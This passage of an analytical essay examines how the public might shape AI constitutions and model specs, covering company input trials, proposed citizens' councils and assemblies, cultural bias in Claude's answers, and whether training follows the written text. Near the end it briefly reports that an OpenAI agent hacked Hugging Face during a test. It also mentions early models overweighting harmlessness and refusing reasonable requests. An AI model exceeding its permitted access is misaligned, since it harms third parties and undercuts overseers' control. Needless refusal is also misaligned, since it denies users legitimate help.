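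Participants in the two companies' main trials did not hear expert evidence or discuss the question with one another, so the trials were closer to opinion surveys than to citizens' assemblies. Meta, which owns Facebook, came closer to an assembly by holding community forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls. Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the programme has grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. The companies still decide how much support is enough and which results to act on.

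### Public influence on the current documents

Public input has somewhat influenced both companies' documents, but neither company has let the public make a decision. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in 2024, after its experiment. Claude's present constitution is a different document, written by the company. Frazier (2026) says in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped it.

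OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Model Spec since 2024 came from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and organised public input. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company gives final approval. Members of the public can comment but have no vote.

OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the text and set the limits, then invited the public to comment on the values and how they are balanced. Developers and users can direct a model only within those limits.

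Public comments after publication can still improve the next version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI treated advice to "love humanity" and be curious as a matter of style and removed it. A panel of users might well have agreed that love of humanity is a value, but OpenAI did not need its consent to remove the advice.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them and have no strong incentive to give up control. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls the lack of adoption frustrating because Anthropic's own experiment had shown that public input was possible and would produce different principles. It calls for public institutions with democratic authority over the principles, and perhaps a legal duty to train the most capable models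 to follow those principles.

### A council to choose constitutions

Kevin Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council is the most detailed of the 2026 proposals. The council would have 100 randomly selected Americans, serving for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool open to submissions from AI companies, universities, non-profits and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess the submissions and test how models behaved under each one.

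Any company that wanted to sell AI models to the federal government would have to train them on one of the three constitutions. It could use other constitutions elsewhere, or give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to do so, and thinks large firms and non-profits would also come to prefer models that met the standard.

A panel is better suited to choosing among finished texts than to drafting one, because members can compare how models trained on each text behave instead of guessing from the wording. But choosing this way gives a lot of power to whoever submits the texts. If every serious candidate came from an AI company, the council could only choose among the companies' values. The signature route helps, but few citizens' groups could afford to train a model to show how well their text worked.

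The council's decision rule would matter too. Suppose it is choosing three constitutions, and 60 members prefer one kind while 40 prefer another. If each member can vote for three, the 60 could choose all three. A proportional rule would probably give the 60 two and the 40 one, which would be a much better use of the three places.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Another proposal concerns how fast companies should develop AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such agreement is not enough, because each company fears that a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

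Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only when they stop trusting the others. The numbers below show how one country might see the situation, with higher numbers being better.

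| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds, so the country needs good evidence of what its rival will do.

Landemore and Tang call for verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Independent evaluators could inspect AI companies' systems, but a rival government would have little reason to trust the results if the companies hired the evaluators and decided how much risk was acceptable. The essay therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

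An assembly suits this task in one respect, because how much risk is acceptable for everyone is a question of value. But the proposal depends heavily on the comparison with a stag hunt. If a country valued a lead over its rival at 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p and slowing down 4p, so racing would be better whatever the rival did. No witness could then persuade the country to slow down. Some officials may well see a lead in AI this way. An assembly could still shift those values by making a race politically damaging, but this would work differently from reassurance and more slowly.

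An assembly would also need to be credible to the Chinese and US governments. The 2021 Global Assembly had members from China and India, so organisers have some experience of recruiting across rival states. However, its members were not trying to restrain either government's most strategic industry. A government that disliked the likely outcome could keep organisers out or pressure members.

### Tang and the Citizens' Track

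Tang's case for public input rests partly on experience in Taiwan. Rose cites Tang's finding that trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020, after the government introduced new digital tools for consultation and changed how it communicated. The rise is encouraging, but the consultations probably explain only part of it, because the country also changed its governing party in those years and handled the start of the pandemic well.

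In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) notes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular rules. A panel could work through the details.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting. By September it was designing a toolkit for local assemblies. A town could use an assembly to decide whether its schools should adopt a chatbot, because it has the power to act on that decision, but it has no such power over a model's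 constitution.

### Which population counts

Each 2026 proposal would involve a different public: American in Frazier's, global in Landemore and Tang's, and partly local in the Citizens' Track. There is no agreed solution to the boundary problem, which is how to decide who should be included. AI models make it worse because the same model serves people in countries with very different values.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with those of 90 countries. The questions cover subjects on which countries differ widely, such as homosexuality, religion and military rule. Claude's answers correlated most closely with Germany's (0.86), the Netherlands' and New Zealand's. The United States came 14th (0.77), and Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) were at the bottom.

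On most questions, Claude's position lay outside the range of the national averages. Pourdavood takes this to mean that no human population holds such views. But a person who gives the highest answer on a scale will also fall outside that range, so millions of individuals may share Claude's positions. The study also cannot separate the constitution's effect from that of the text the model learned from.

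Its other main result, which is harder to explain away, is that Claude changed how it presented its advice to users in different countries but hardly changed the advice itself. Pourdavood tested this by rewriting the questions as requests for advice, for instance from a father whose son had just come out as gay, and adding that the user was writing from one of 12 countries.

A worldwide panel would not remove the conflict over values. If most of its members disapproved of homosexuality, they could make models give Swedish families advice that many of those families would find cruel. Separate constitutions for each country would avoid this, and *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing public process for writing such constitutions for models that countries develop for themselves. But a national constitution might not protect the gay son of a conservative father in a country where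 most people disapprove of homosexuality, which is where he most needs protection.

A public body does not have to decide every answer a model gives. OpenAI's Model Spec separates a small number of fixed rules from defaults that users can change. Users who dislike a default on tone or detail can ask for something else, so it matters much less which public chose those defaults. It matters most for the fixed rules and for advice that affects someone other than the user.

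### What members can judge

Members may not foresee what a principle does in practice. In Anthropic's pilots, confused participants proposed rules that had nothing to do with a chatbot's behaviour. Experts can also fail to foresee the effects. Anthropic's first models in the trial answered the prompt "hey" by apologising for harmful responses they had never given, because Anthropic had put too much weight on harmlessness in training. Anthropic doubts that its team could have trained the models without working closely with the method's original developers.

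Rose replies that the public should set values and priorities while experts put them into practice. This division works for many choices, such as which software to use, but fails when the technical choice is also a value judgement. For example, the weight on harmlessness determined how often the models would refuse reasonable requests to avoid answering dangerous ones. People who agree on every principle can still disagree about how often that should happen.

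Panels could judge such trade-offs if they saw the results. Developers could train three versions of a model that weigh the competing values differently, let members talk to each, and show them how often each refused legitimate requests or gave dangerous help. This would cost more than a survey, and members would still need experts to warn them of effects that don't show up in a conversation. But experts have no special authority over the final choice. OpenAI itself says that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make on questions of ethics.

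### Minorities and a shared text

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose would also govern people who rejected them. Anthropic's trial reduced this problem by requiring support in both of the groups that Polis identified, but not every minority forms its own group. If 5 per cent of each group opposed a principle and everyone else supported it, the principle would score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. That is far above the 0.723 threshold, so the principle would pass even if the 5 per cent were the people it would harm.

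The same threshold can keep out rules that would protect a minority. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project supplied example statements, including one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. No such principle is among the final 75, presumably because too few people in at least one group agreed with it. The final list does include the principle on disability, so broad agreement can protect some minorities, but only those the majority already wants to protect.

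Organisers could exempt basic protections from votes, as many countries do with constitutional rights. But if a company chose those protections alone, it would regain much of the power it had given up. It might be better for a public body to propose them and for affected groups to be heard before anyone approves the list. Offering several constitutions would also help, provided that the people who need the protection make the choice.

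### Whether training follows the text

A legitimate constitution achieves little if the model doesn't follow it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a given principle. It also cited earlier work in which a few general principles made models fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. That finer control is harder to get from a public constitution, because people agree most easily on general principles, and a model can satisfy one like "Choose the response that is most acceptable" in almost any way.

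Frazier considers constitutions very effective and describes Anthropic's recent models as arguably its most aligned. OpenAI is more cautious about its own document. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally contradict it, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not hold in new situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. It also mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

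This weakens the case for a constitution-writing assembly less than it first appears, since laws are also imperfectly enforced, but it does mean that someone has to keep testing the models. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test cases that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and compliance has improved from model to model. OpenAI wrote those tests and chose how to score them. A public body could commission its own tests from an independent evaluator and have some of its members check whether the scoring matched what they had meant.

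### Whether companies must comply

Anthropic and OpenAI could both have ignored their participants. Frazier's plan is stronger because it would put government contracts at stake. A company that earned little from such contracts could still refuse, and the plan would not cover models that were never sold to the government. A law could bind every developer, but it would also give the state a say in the values of models that people consult about politics and religion. A government that chose the council's briefing material or the agency that tests the models could steer the result without overruling a vote.

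Companies also have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests. They may be legally liable for what a model does, and they see misuse that a panel does not. But these reasons justify letting a company reply to a panel more than letting it ignore one. A company could promise in advance to adopt any change that wins 80 per cent support, as Gdańsk's mayor did for the city's assemblies. It could list a few exceptions, such as illegal content or serious physical danger. If it objected to any other change, it would publish its objection and let the panel vote again. OpenAI could have tried this in 2025 with the change on tailored political content that it refused. It had access to the participants, knew their reasons and had a strong argument of its own.
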